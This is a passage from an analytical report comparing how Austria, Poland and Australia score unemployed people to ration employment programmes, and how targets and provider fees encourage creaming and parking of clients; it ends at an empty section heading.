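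Outsiders could check very little of this. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reports that the AMS released only two of the model's 96 versions. In 2019 epicenter.works asked for the full weights, including those for the long-term outcome, which decided who was in the low segment. The AMS (2019) replied that documenting the other versions would cost about 4,500 euros. It had paid about 237,000 euros before tax to have the model developed.

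### What each segment would get

The AMS wanted to change how it rationed help because it believed its money was achieving less and less. Marte-Huainigg's figures show that the long-term jobless rose from 14 percent of the registered unemployed in 2009 to 35 percent in 2017, and were still 33 percent in 2019 after several good years. According to the slides, part of the problem was that some programmes' results no longer matched the effort. The new strategy was to spend less on people with high chances of finding work, concentrate resources on those with medium chances and offer something cheaper to those with low chances.

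People in the high segment would mostly get job listings and a light service. Eppel and colleagues list a few exceptions, such as training at a future workplace, help with job search and travel subsidies. Buchinger justified excluding this group from longer programmes by saying that such programmes tend to prolong the unemployment of people who would soon have found work.

The medium segment would get the most attention from AMS staff and full access to training, wage subsidies and created jobs. Caseworkers would see these clients more often to go over the latest job offer or prepare for a course.

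The AMS planned a new service for the low segment, run by outside organisations, with counselling, workshops, and help with applications and health problems. According to *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a December 2019 AMS script for caseworkers, an information day was compulsory and everything after it voluntary. Clients who took part would have fewer appointments at the AMS, while those who declined would have at least one every four months. The service put personal stability ahead of quick placement, and the AMS hoped for equal or better results at a lower cost.

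The plan, or at least the way it was described, became more restrictive over time. In April 2019 Buchinger wrote that the use of the score for programmes was still undecided. The board then had in mind larger wage subsidies for people with lower long-term chances, and it wanted the most expensive programmes to depend on a favourable judgement by the caseworker or the outside counsellors. In the later version that Eppel and colleagues describe, only the medium segment kept full access.

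Even then, people in target groups set by policy, such as those over 50 and people with disabilities, would remain eligible whatever their segment. Buchinger acknowledged that older people were over-represented in the low segment, so this exemption would have covered many of its members, though it did not guarantee them a place. He also wrote that the AMS was still discussing whether the score should count within the target groups.

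Austrian law made the rule harder to relax. One of the country's public ombudsmen wanted people with poor prospects to be free to choose whether to take a created job. Buchinger replied that the AMS could pay for a programme only if it judged that the programme served the person's return to work, and that the offer was then binding. A pessimistic forecast could therefore give the AMS a reason to refuse a programme the client wanted.

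### Is this creaming?

The AMS design did not involve creaming in its usual form, because the agency planned to keep the people with the best prospects out of its expensive programmes. In that respect, its rule was better than a raw placement target.

The risk of creaming was within the medium segment. The AMS would still have had too few places for everyone in it, and people there had very different prospects. Under the performance indicators Marte-Huainigg lists for 2020, the AMS would measure the effectiveness of training only for the medium segment. If it measured this by how many participants had jobs afterwards, as employment services usually do, offices had a reason to fill their courses with the people in the segment with the best prospects, and the segment rule would not have stopped them.

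The same indicators increased the risk of parking. The AMS excluded the low segment from its measures of programme success and of how long clients stayed registered. It also suspended a target for the share of low-segment clients who received programmes, saying that the new counselling service was still being set up. The exclusion had an advantage, since an office could have sent a low-segment client on a course without hurting its figures if the course failed. But a success would not have improved its results on these measures either, and the client would have taken a place from someone whose outcome counted.

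The indicators used the segment assigned by the computer, even if a caseworker had corrected it, so an office could not improve its results by relabelling difficult clients as low.

Whether the low segment amounts to parking depends on the counselling people receive. Buchinger told the ombud that the outside centres would give people at least twice as much attention as the AMS's own advice zones. Going to such a centre every week and getting help with debts would not be parking. A man who attends only the information day and then sees his caseworker three times a year comes much closer to being parked, even if he chose to decline the rest.

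Defending the exchange for the AMS, Buchinger wrote that for people on the margins of the labour market, intensive support often does more than training or created jobs. A claim about effects was the right kind of reason to give, but AMAS could not supply the evidence for it because it did not estimate programme effects. When Eppel and colleagues tested the spending rule, the results for created jobs and wage subsidies were evidence against it.

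### "The market discriminates"

The most detailed criticism based on these papers is *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, by Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020). They argue that AMAS built the existing disadvantages of women, older people, immigrants and people in poor health into its scores. Members of these groups were then more likely to be placed in the low segment and lose support. With less support, fewer of them would find work, and the yearly update would include their poor results in the next round of scores.

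The AMS did not deny that prejudice affected the scores. Caseworkers were to respond to accusations of discrimination by saying that the labour market partly discriminated but the model did not. The AMS gave epicenter.works the example of a 52-year-old man with a long career and a university-level job, who is dismissed after his health breaks down and can no longer do that work. It said that a score that ignored his age and illness would rate his chances as excellent, and he would feel that nobody was taking him seriously.

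The AMS's example is a good one, and it could have been extended to a man of 45 in the same position, who is too young for the over-50s exemption and has no recognised disability. If his real chances were middling, a score that overstated them would have moved him into the high segment, and he would have lost access to most retraining, because a system cannot direct help towards a disadvantage that its scores hide.

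This defends the score as a description but leaves open what the AMS should do with it. In *Bias does not equal bias*, which uses AMAS as its case, the mathematician Paola Lopez asks whether what is measured differs from what one wants to measure, and whether any difference comes from social inequality or from a conceptual error. The AMS answered only the complaint about inequality. If the purpose is to find out who would benefit from a course, even a perfectly accurate estimate of a person's chance of finding work is the wrong measure.

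The feedback loop that Allhutter and colleagues fear depends on the same missing evidence, because taking programmes away from the low segment would lower people's scores only if those programmes would have got them into jobs. Their argument is also weaker on the first day of an unemployment spell, when only 4 percent of people with complete records were in the low segment, than a year later.

Allhutter and colleagues also quote the Ombudsman Board, a parliamentary watchdog, which observed that if forecasts of low chances kept coming true, the AMS had not managed to improve those people's prospects. Any success with the low segment would have made the forecasts look less accurate, which an agency should acknowledge when it cites accuracy as proof of quality.

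### Women, and the safeguards that changed

How a lower score affected women depended on where they stood on the scale. Suppose a 38-year-old shop worker in a middling local labour market has completed an apprenticeship and worked for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment, and has not taken part in any programmes. In the published regression, a man with this record has a 67 percent chance of finding work and goes into the high segment. A woman with the same record and a small child has a 61 percent chance and goes into the medium segment, where she would get more help than he would. Near the lower cut-off, the same reduction could deprive a woman of access to programmes.

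Holl and colleagues report that, among people with complete records at the start of a spell of unemployment, 21 percent of women and 39 percent of men were in the high segment, while 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men were in the low segment. But Buchinger told the ombud that women were under-represented in the low segment. These statements can both be true, because most people reach the low segment late in a spell, and Buchinger reported that women who had been out of work for a long time had better chances than comparable men.

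The documents give little support to the fear that AMAS would generally push women to the bottom. The AMS's promises of extra money for women were less reliable. AlgorithmWatch reports that Johannes Kopf, who headed the AMS with Buchinger, answered critics by pointing to its commitment to spend half of its resources on women. In April 2019 Buchinger wrote that women would still get more than their proportional share, but not necessarily 50 percent, because the minister had changed the targets. Allhutter and colleagues, citing a 2019 analysis by Lopez, report that the equal-funding policy had ended. The March 2020 training slides tell caseworkers to reply that women get 3.5 percentage points more of the budget, but don't state the baseline.

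In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the labour ministry still described extra support for women and other disadvantaged groups as its top priority. Special programmes for women did continue, including one that trained them for skilled trades and technical jobs. But a safeguard that a minister can withdraw is not part of the scoring system, and the AMS should not have cited it as if it were.

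Refugees had less protection than women. Buchinger wrote that refugees were over-represented in the low segment and that the minister's targets no longer treated them as a priority group. He expected them to keep getting more than their share of outside counselling. Any access to programmes would depend on whether the AMS thought a programme would raise their chances, and he suggested that AMAS might help it judge this.

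### The caseworker as a safeguard

The AMS's other usual reply was that caseworkers decide. AMAS gave a "second opinion", and staff could change a client's segment and record why. They were to consider what the data left out, such as motivation, informal skills and personal contacts. They could change any segment assignment except those set by the fixed rules for young people and job offers. Caseworkers could move a client up without an outside check, but before they could move one down into the low segment, outside assessors had to test and interview the client, and the assessors' finding could override the caseworker's decision.

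When the AMS compared early forecasts with caseworkers' own judgements, the two agreed in three out of four cases. Where they differed, the caseworkers tended to be slightly more pessimistic. This gave the AMS a reason to check downward corrections, since caseworkers were more likely to err by being too pessimistic about clients.

Allhutter and colleagues doubt that caseworkers would have had time to correct the system's scores. A caseworker was supposed to explain the score to the client, discuss the main factors behind it, decide whether it was right and give reasons for any change. But the ministry expected the system to save staff time. Allhutter and colleagues also point out that a caseworker has no way of knowing which forecasts are wrong, and that staff in Poland hardly ever changed the profile their system proposed.

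Buchinger was confident that the computer and the caseworker together would "certainly" give the best results. The comparison he cited could not show that, because it measured how often the two agreed, not which was right. A caseworker who corrected a score well would have put the client in the proper segment, but she would still have had to apply a spending rule based on the assumption, made without evidence, that people with poor chances gain less from the expensive programmes.

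## Poland: the disclosed scoring sheet, office fieldwork and the state audit

From 2014 to 2019, every local employment office in Poland had to interview its clients and use the points score to sort them into the three assistance profiles. As in the Austrian plan, most of the help was meant for people in the middle group. The AMS published much of its method, but the Polish labour ministry kept the questions, the points and the cut-offs secret.

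### A leak and a lawsuit

The 2014 statute listed what people in each profile could receive, but not how to assign people to profiles. A ministerial regulation added 15 factors for staff to consider, such as "commitment to independent job search", but the weight of each factor and the remaining assignment rules were only in the software.

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the scoring sheet was disclosed. In 2014 the online journal *Dziennik Internautów* published a leaked copy of the questionnaire, along with the ministry's internal materials for staff. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, then asked the ministry for the algorithm as public information and sued when it refused. A Warsaw administrative court ruled for the foundation in April 2016, and the scoring rules became public.

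The ministry had argued, with some reason, that people would cheat if they knew the points. The legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas reports in *Profiling the Unemployed* (an article, not the World Bank review of the same title) that clients did try to game the system. They could do so because the score depended heavily on what they said about themselves.

### Twenty-four questions

The software filled in the answers to eight of the 24 questions from the register: age, sex, schooling, work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work, and any refused offers or missed appointments. A caseworker filled in the other 16 during the interview. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with a maximum total of 155, and a higher total was supposed to mean that the person was less employable. People with more than 22 points went into profile II, or into profile III if they had more than 59.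 Women got one point for their sex and men got none.

The calculation may have been slightly more complicated. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that the software grouped the answers under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness for work, and multiplied the points by coefficients before comparing the result with the cut-offs. The example below uses the plain total that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe, so it shows how the points worked but might not match the software's exact result.

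The table gives two scores for a hypothetical 52-year-old woman, one based on frank answers and the other on answers a friend at the employment office might have told her to give. She left school after the lower-secondary level, lives in a remote village, speaks no foreign language and has been out of work for 14 months. She looks after her mother, so she cannot say when she could start a job, and the minimum wage would not cover the bus fare and a carer.

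| Question | Frank answer | Points | Coached answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Woman | 1 | Same | 1 |
| Age | 52 | 5 | Same | 5 |
| Schooling | Lower-secondary | 8 | Same | 8 |
| Foreign languages | None | 7 | Same | 7 |
| Disability | None certified | 0 | Same | 0 |
| Time out of work | 14 months | 2 | Same | 2 |
| Place of residence | Remote village | 5 | Same | 5 |
| Main reason for registering | Health insurance | 4 | Job offers | 0 |
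| Would she register if already insured? | No | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Does she expect to find work? | No, the office should find it | 7 | Yes, with support | 0 |
| Her own job search | At least three methods | 0 | Same | 0 |
| Has she prepared a CV or letter in the last month? | No | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Minimum-wage job or no job? | No job | 7 | Job | 0 |
| Reason to work, apart from income | Providing for her family | 1 | Keeping active | 0 |
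| When could she start? | Cannot tell | 8 | Immediately | 0 |
| **Total** | | **63** | | **28** |

Her schooling, her village and her duty to look after her mother are the same in both columns. The nine questions left out could only add points, so her frank answers put her in profile III however she answers those nine, while the coached answers leave her 32 points short of it.

Attitudes could outweigh circumstances. The worst answers on sex, age, schooling, languages, disability, time out of work and place of residence add up to 37 points, which is not enough for profile III, the bottom group. The worst answers to nine questions about motives, expectations and effort add up to 62, so a healthy young graduate in Warsaw could in principle have ended up in profile III because of those answers.

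### Where the points came from

Officials drew up the points in meetings. Participants interviewed by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur recalled "brainstorming" and "disputes" between ministry staff and representatives of eight local offices. The team had a first version with points by the end of January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute. They based it mostly on their own experience and only loosely on research. The ministry later brought in a statistician, but only to make the questionnaire more reliable and to divide clients into groups of a chosen size.

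*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska 2021) examines the ministry's statistical reports to establish how the profiling questionnaire was designed. The designers treated the answers as signs of a hidden quality called employment potential, much as answers on a maths test are taken as signs of mathematical ability. Most profiling models instead predict an outcome that analysts can later check. The Polish designers judged the questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises when answers to a set of questions tend to go together.

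When alpha was too low, the designers changed the points. On the readiness questions they raised it from 0.395 to above 0.7, the usual threshold for an acceptable scale. On the distance questions it was still below 0.6 at the end of 2014. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues object that the method makes no sense for distance, because it treats age and address as results of a hidden trait. More practically, a high alpha does not show whether people with more points take longer to find work. This may explain some odd values, such as 7 points for speaking no foreign language but only 2 for being out of work for one to two years.

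The designers did not properly test whether the score measured what it was meant to. They took it as a good sign that office staff did not object in large numbers.

They also decided the size of the groups in advance. The first target was 20 percent of clients in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10 percent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament and the public did not know about either target.

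An agency with a fixed budget can reasonably choose a cut-off to fit the number of places available. American states do this when they work down a list of claimants ranked by a tested prediction. Poland, however, applied its cut-offs to a total score that nobody had checked against later employment.

The ministry also missed its own targets. Niklas gives the early shares as 2 percent in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III, and they stayed close to that until 2019. Profile III was about twice as large as the ministry had planned.

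All this supports Desiere and colleagues, who classed the Polish system as a set of fixed rules, over Kern and colleagues, who listed it as statistical. It also means that the designers did not fit the score to people's chances of finding work or to how much a programme would improve those chances. The placement goal came instead from how the ministry judged and rewarded the offices.

### What each profile could get

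| Profile | What the law allowed | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Mainly job placement, with other help in "justified" cases | Looking for work and cooperating with the office |
| II | Job placement, counselling, training, work experience, subsidised jobs, start-up grants and help with moving or commuting | Looking for work and taking part in programmes, with loss of registration for refusing |
| III | Services from outside contractors and two kinds of optional programme | No duty to look for work |

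In practice, people in profile III got even less help than the few measures listed in their entry. Contractors worked in few places and offices rarely set up the optional programmes, so most people in the group had nothing to apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected between 300,000 and 400,000 people a year.

The one real advantage of profile III was that people kept their free public health insurance without having to look for work or accept offers. People in profiles I and II could lose it if they did not look for work or if they refused an offer. People in Poland get this insurance by registering as unemployed, and it matters more to most of them than unemployment benefit, since fewer than 17 percent received the benefit in the 2010s. For someone who was too ill to work but had no disability pension, keeping the insurance without these conditions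 could be worth more than a place on a course. This exemption also gave people who wanted only the insurance a reason to score badly.

Officials had these people in mind when they designed the system. Employment offices had long complained that the insurance rule filled their registers with people who did not want a job. The ministry had tried to change the rule, but the finance ministry did not agree. Some members of the design team told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur that the algorithm was a way around a bad law they could not change. An office does these people no harm by not offering them courses they do not want, so "parking" is the wrong word for leaving them alone.

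The score did not distinguish people who lacked interest in work from people who wanted work but had poor prospects. Points for lack of interest, age, schooling and disability all counted towards the same cut-off, and everyone above it lost access to the same programmes. A single direct question about whether the person wanted help, with a right to change the answer later, would have separated the two groups better. People in profile III had no right of appeal.

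Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that in 2019 the state audit office, NIK, called this exclusion "discriminating" and contrary to the right to equal treatment. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, NIK also concluded that the lack of support had helped to entrench unemployment in the group. The finding that people were shut out is well supported, since three separate studies had already reached it. The claim about entrenched unemployment is harder to establish because it depends on how many of these people would have found work if offered a programme.

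### Five minutes with a caseworker

The ministry promoted profiling as an objective replacement for the personal judgement of office staff. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska studied how staff used profiling in practice, drawing on ministry statistics and interviews with staff and unemployed people.

In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. Each caseworker of this kind had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. Some offices held the interviews in shared rooms where others could listen. One man told the researchers that the caseworker had simply started asking him questions. He did not know that there were three profiles or which one he had been given.

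The ministry told caseworkers not to show clients the possible answers. A question about what clients could do to become easier to employ therefore sounded open-ended, but caseworkers had to match each reply to a fixed list. The list included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, and working without a contract, which Polish labour law does not allow.

The listed reasons why a person found it hard to get work left out common problems such as homelessness and a criminal record. One caseworker entered homelessness as "too much competition", reasoning that employers do not want people without an address. Staff also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed caseworkers in 190 offices in 2019, and 82 percent said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews.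 Two people in the same circumstances could therefore get different scores from different caseworkers.

Staff could also change the profile the computer assigned, but they changed only 0.58 percent of profiles in the first months. About half of the caseworkers had never changed one. They had to type in a reason for each change and saw an on-screen reminder that the system recorded it. The share of changed profiles later rose but stayed below 4 percent.

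Staff did not necessarily agree with the 96 to 99 percent of profiles they left uncorrected. In the 2019 survey, a third of caseworkers said they usually or always left a result alone when it seemed wrong to them. Others could get the profile they wanted by choosing different answers during the interview, which did not count as a correction. The low correction rate is therefore good evidence that the formal safeguard did little, but much weaker evidence of how often staff steered the outcome. The designers nevertheless cited the rarity of corrections in support of the score, although they acknowledged in their own reports that staff avoided making them.

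### "Picking raisins"

People assigned to profile II had the right to apply for a programme, but there were far too few places. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in a programme. At that level of provision, there would have been about one place for every five people in profile II. Someone still had to choose among them, and the score didn't help because everyone in the profile had the same rights.

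The 2014 reform gave offices a reason to choose the strongest candidates. Offices with better results received extra money, which they could use to pay staff bonuses. The law allowed offices to give people in profile I, who had the best prospects, a course only in exceptional cases. One senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about encouraging staff to use this exception for motivated clients because it would raise the office's results. "You have to pick raisins and invest in them", said the manager, who also mentioned the bonuses and the minister's pleasure at the figures.

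This is textbook creaming, described by someone who was in charge of it. A rule meant to keep money from people who would find work anyway was being used to improve the figures. The scale must have been limited, however, since profile I contained only 2 percent of the unemployed. Profile II left much more room for creaming. An evaluation cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff gave programmes to the "more promising" cases, but we can't tell from this how much stronger those people were than the ones who missed out.

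The manager's account also does not show how much the bonuses mattered. A caseworker with one place and five applicants may pick the most motivated person without thinking about bonuses, because that person seems most likely to turn up and finish the course. This is partly reasonable, since motivation may make the course more effective. But motivation may also make a person more likely to find a job without the course, and an office that cannot tell these effects apart will often mistake one for the other.

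Staff treated people in profile III differently for reasons that had little to do with bonuses. One office saw them as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for people in profile II. A caseworker there was relieved that she didn't have to look after them: "I don't waste my time and I don't waste hers". She believed that most of them were uninterested in work or too ill for it, and that her time was better spent on people she could help. The rule kept these clients out of regular programmes, so they would have gained little from longer meetings, and parking them was the sensible course for a busy caseworker.

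### What counts as a success

Two indicators measure the offices' results. Employment effectiveness is the share of people who find work after a programme. Cost effectiveness is the amount spent for each person who finds work. According to the Ministry of Family, Labour and Social Policy, since 2014 a programme has counted as a success only if the participant works for at least 30 days within three months of finishing it.

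The older measure was looser. According to an earlier NIK audit, it counted people as employed if they left the register within three months of the programme or did not sign on again in that time. Someone who moved abroad or gave up looking for work could therefore count as a success. In a 2015 summary of its audit of 2011 to 2013, NIK concluded that the ministry's figure for internships and training was too high by nearly a third. Start-up grants and job-creation subsidies counted as successes as soon as the office paid the money, even though some of the people hired were back on the register within days.

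NIK worked out its own figures, which counted only people who had found a job on the open market within three months and had not signed on again:

| Programme | In work within three months | Still in work after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Internships | 33 to 39 percent | 23 to 29 percent |
| Training | 18 to 21 percent | 12 to 17 percent |

The auditors also found employers who took on dozens of interns at public expense and hired few or none of them afterwards. Most offices did not track participants long term. NIK wanted the indicators to reflect how long jobs lasted.

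The 30-day rule partly addressed this, since a person no longer counts just for leaving the register. But someone who works for 30 days and then loses the job still counts as much as someone who stays for ten years. NIK wrote after the 2014 reform that its own recommendations remained valid.

Neither the ministry's measure nor NIK's compares participants with similar people who had no help. NIK's criticism was that many of the jobs were not real or did not last, not that people would have found them anyway. A stricter test of lasting work would be more accurate, but it could worsen creaming, because people with good work records are also the most likely to keep a job for a year.

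The cost indicator adds to the incentive to favour easy cases. In the earlier invented example of a 1,000 euro refresher course for the 70 percent group and a 6,000 euro programme for the 15 percent group, an added job cost twice as much in the weaker group. The Polish indicator would divide the spending by everyone in work afterwards, which is 75 percent of the stronger group and 30 percent of the weaker one. The result would be about 1,300 euros for the stronger group and 20,000 for the weaker one, so the weaker group would appear fifteen times as expensive to help.

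### Before and after the algorithm

Creaming in Polish employment offices began before the algorithm. Until the 2014 reform, the law gave priority to groups such as the long-term unemployed, the young, the old and single parents. Shortly before the reform, these groups made up around 90 percent of the unemployed, so the priority excluded hardly anyone and staff chose whom to help. Critics complained that staff favoured people with better skills. Supporters of profiling presented it as a remedy for this and for differences between offices.

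The remedy reduced staff discretion, but staff could still choose among people in profile II, and the same reform rewarded them for good results. The remedy also barred about a third of the unemployed from the regular programmes, which the old rules had not done. Judging by the interviews, creaming continued. It is unknown whether it became more or less common, because neither the interviews nor the audits compared the people who got places with the eligible people who did not, in both periods.

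The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it on data protection grounds. This ended the formal exclusion of profile III, but the indicators remained. In August 2024 the ministry said they were still in use and that regional authorities drew on them when setting the criteria for distributing money from the Labour Fund, which pays for the programmes. It also said they had made the use of that money more rational, although neither indicator measures a programme effect.

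A new labour market law replaced the 2004 one on 1 June 2025. Skóbel and Kocemba (2026) note in *Możliwości finansowania form pomocy dla osób bezrobotnych i poszukujących pracy* that it widened the range of people employment offices can serve. According to a summary from the employment office in Mońki (Powiatowy Urząd Pracy w Mońkach), one of the law's declared aims is to make the offices more effective.

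The indicators remained in use after this change too. The national table for the year before the law, gov.pl's *Wskaźniki efektywności podstawowych form aktywizacji zawodowej uzyskane przez PUP w 2024 roku*, gives an employment effectiveness of 83.0 percent and a cost of about 19,800 złoty per person employed. For 2025, gov.pl's *Wskaźniki efektywności podstawowych form aktywizacji zawodowej uzyskane w powiatowych urzędach pracy* gives 82.6 percent and about 21,900 złoty. It is less clear whether staff still get a bonus for good figures, as they did when the manager talked about raisins.

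The table also lists each office separately. In Lower Silesia in 2025, the office in Zgorzelec reached 89.2 percent and the one in Wałbrzych 68.5 percent. Zgorzelec may run better programmes, but it may also have more jobs nearby or pick stronger candidates. If 80 of every 100 participants in Zgorzelec would have found work anyway, and 50 of every 100 in Wałbrzych, then Wałbrzych added about twice as many jobs per participant despite its lower figure.

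## Australia: provider payments, staff surveys and inquiries

The Polish indicators compare employment offices without adjusting for how many jobs are nearby or how employable their clients are. Australia adjusted for both in the ratings it long gave its employment contractors. Its score for job seekers also has a sounder basis than Poland's, and the government uses it to direct more help to people with more barriers to work. But private companies and charities deliver that help, and they earn most of their fees when clients get jobs and stay in them. A job seeker may therefore qualify for help that her provider has little financial reason to give.

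### The questions behind the score

People who claim an unemployment payment for the first time fill in a questionnaire called the Job Seeker Snapshot, which takes about ten minutes online. Their answers, together with some facts from their benefit records, produce the JSCI score. *Job Seeker Snapshot* (2022), an overview by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), lists the possible answers on each topic, including work in the past two years, schooling, disability, English, housing, criminal record, region and time on benefits over the past ten years. Some of the categories are quite narrow. The transport question, for example, has separate answers for people who have their own vehicle, can use someone else's, rely on public transport or have none of these. Clients can also report personal problems such as a gambling addiction, grief, family violence or insomnia.

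To turn the answers into a score, the department fits a logistic regression to the records of past job seekers. An answer adds to the score if people who gave it were more likely to become long-term unemployed than otherwise similar people. The department occasionally repeats the analysis with newer data to see which factors still matter and whether to add others. This is a much sounder way to set points than the Polish method, in which officials agreed on them in meetings. But the overview omits the points for each answer and the cut-offs, so readers cannot calculate a client's score from it, although they can approximate one from the Austrian regression.

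Official descriptions differ on what the score predicts. DEWR calls it the risk of long-term unemployment. Parliament of Australia's *Genesis and context for this inquiry*, the opening chapter of a 2023 report on employment services, calls it the likelihood of leaving income support within 12 months. These are not quite the same, since a person can leave income support without finding work, either because a partner starts earning more or because she gives up claiming it.

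The score also depends on what people are willing to disclose. DEWR concedes in its May 2026 discussion paper, *Shaping the future of employment services*, that the assessment does not make people comfortable enough to disclose circumstances that affect the help they need. A woman who has fled a violent partner and does not mention it on a web form will look more employable than she is. AMES (2008), an organisation that works with migrants and refugees, made a similar complaint to an earlier review of the JSCI, saying that the system did not always identify refugees as highly disadvantaged. The current JSCI has a separate component for recent refugees.

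### Online or with a provider

The current system, Workforce Australia, began in July 2022. It sends people with lower scores to an online service, where they manage their own job search, and people with higher scores to a contracted provider. Anyone in the online service can ask for a provider instead.

This split removes many of the people likely to find work anyway from providers' caseloads, which limits the scope for creaming. Austria planned a similarly light service for its high segment. An expert panel had proposed the online service in its 2018 report *I Want to Work*, intending the savings to pay for more intensive help for disadvantaged people. Parliament of Australia's *Critique and analysis of the current Australian system*, another chapter of the 2023 report, records that witnesses doubted whether the government had reinvested the money in this way.

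According to DEWR's discussion paper, over 800,000 people had started in the online service by April 2026, and 79.7 percent had left employment services before reaching its 12-month limit. People can leave without finding a job, and many of these people would have found one without the service. About one in eight reach the limit, and the department then refers them to a provider. Some of them probably needed a provider from the start, but it is hard to say how many, because even an accurate forecast of low risk will be wrong for some people.

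For the rest, the score helps determine which service people enter and how much a provider can earn from them, but the provider decides how much help each client gets. DEWR describes the result as a largely standardised service for people with very different needs.

### What an easy and a hard client are worth

Providers receive an engagement payment when a new client starts, regardless of what happens afterwards. DEWR's *Workforce Australia Services Provider Payments* lists this payment as A$1,281.60, or half that for a client who transfers. Providers also receive a progress payment of A$801 for work that brings a client closer to being ready for a job. The remaining fees are for outcomes and are due when a client has been in work for 4, 12 and 26 weeks. Some of these outcome fees include a bonus for the most disadvantaged clients, who have been out of work for a very long time. An earlier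 fee sheet, DEWR's *Workforce Australia Employment Services Provider Payments*, listed engagement and progress payments of A$1,200 and A$750, so both have risen by 6.8 percent.

The government owes a provider outcome fees even if the client found the job without the provider. *Options*, an internal department paper published by the freedom-of-information website Right to Know, states this rule and justifies it by the work that providers do in equipping clients to find and keep jobs. The rule also has a practical case, because a provider paid only for jobs it had found would claim credit for every job, and the department would have to settle thousands of disputes. The department now verifies 75 percent of outcomes automatically from the hours and earnings that clients declare.

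The table illustrates the consequences with two clients, a kitchen hand who has been out of work for eight months and a man who has been out of work for six years and has a criminal record and no car. The engagement payment is the official one. The other figures are invented, including the outcome fees, which are twice as high for the second client because he is harder to place. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that each client either stays in work for 26 weeks or earns the provider no outcome fee.

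| | Kitchen hand | Man six years out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement payment | $1,281.60 | $1,281.60 |
| Total outcome fees if he stays in work | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Chance of this without help | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of this with help | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Cost of the help | $250 | $2,000 |
| Provider's expected margin without helping | $2,481.60 | $1,881.60 |
| Provider's expected margin after helping | $2,531.60 | $481.60 |

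Helping the kitchen hand raises expected fees by $300 and costs $250, a gain of $50. Helping the other man raises them by $600 but costs $2,000, a loss of $1,400. A provider that cares only about money will therefore help the first and park the second, although the programme effect is 10 percentage points for both and the fee for the harder client is twice as high. The provider still expects to make nearly $1,900 from the second man without helping him.

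The progress payment only narrows the gap. Even if the help is certain to earn the extra $801, the provider is still $599 better off doing nothing. To pay for itself, the help would have to raise this client's chance of lasting work by about 20 percentage points. Alternatively, the government could raise his outcome fees to about $12,000, but it would then pay that much for some people who would have found work anyway.

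An Australian provider mostly takes the clients it is sent, so the fee does not reward creaming in quite the same way as a raw placement rate. The provider can expect $1,200 from the kitchen hand's 40 percent chance of working without help, whether or not it helps him. Its profit from helping is the fee times the programme effect, minus the cost of the help. In theory, outcome fees therefore reward providers for raising a client's chance of working, but only when they can do so cheaply, which gives them a reason to park people who need expensive help. Providers also have to guess the effect, and an adviser with a large caseload may assume that the clients who look closest to a job are the ones most worth her time.

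### Stars and licences

Under the contracts that ran until 2022, the department also rated provider sites from one to five stars, and a provider could lose business over a poor rating. The department used a regression to predict what each site should achieve given its clients and local labour market, then awarded stars according to how far the site's results were above or below the prediction. This was an improvement on the Polish league tables, because a site did not get a poor rating merely for being in a town with few jobs.

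The correction accounts only for recorded information, as with any adjusted target. An adviser can still favour a single mother whose sister can mind the children over one without such help who gave identical answers to the Snapshot.

The adjustment also leaves out the cost of adding an outcome, although it can lower the number the department expects from clients like the man who has been out of work for six years. In the example, spending $2,000 on him adds a tenth of an outcome on average, while spending the same total on eight clients like the kitchen hand adds eight-tenths. If each added outcome improves the rating about equally, a site trying to raise its rating will spend the money on clients like the kitchen hand.

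Providers can also influence a client's record, because they can fill in or update the Snapshot on the client's behalf. A client who looks more disadvantaged may bring higher fees and a lower expected result. According to the Department of Social Services' *Job Seeker Classification Instrument Guidelines* (2021), a March 2020 change stopped providers in the disability employment service, which uses the same instrument, from lowering a client's recorded level of education or qualifications. The ban suggests that officials saw a risk of manipulation, but it does not show that manipulation was common, since some of the changes may have been honest corrections.

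Workforce Australia replaced the star ratings with a Provider Performance Framework, which also covers service quality and contract compliance. The department reviews licences every year, and providers with weak results can lose theirs. Jobs still count for most in the overall rating. Parliament of Australia's *Commissioning, funding and regulatory culture*, the 2023 report's chapter on payments, quotes the provider Angus Knight as saying that a provider needs a "High" for sustained employment to be rated "High" overall, but only a "Moderate" on everything else.

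Specialist providers told the same inquiry that the framework did not allow for the extra work their clients need. Yilabara Solutions, whose clients are almost all Aboriginal, reported that 32 percent had criminal records and 20 percent were homeless. It said it was still expected to place people at the same rate as other providers. A provider for migrants estimated that working through an interpreter doubles the time a client takes. Both providers had an interest in easier targets, but a client's fee and expected result can easily fail to reflect extra time such as that spent working through an interpreter.

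### Evidence from reviews, staff and outcomes

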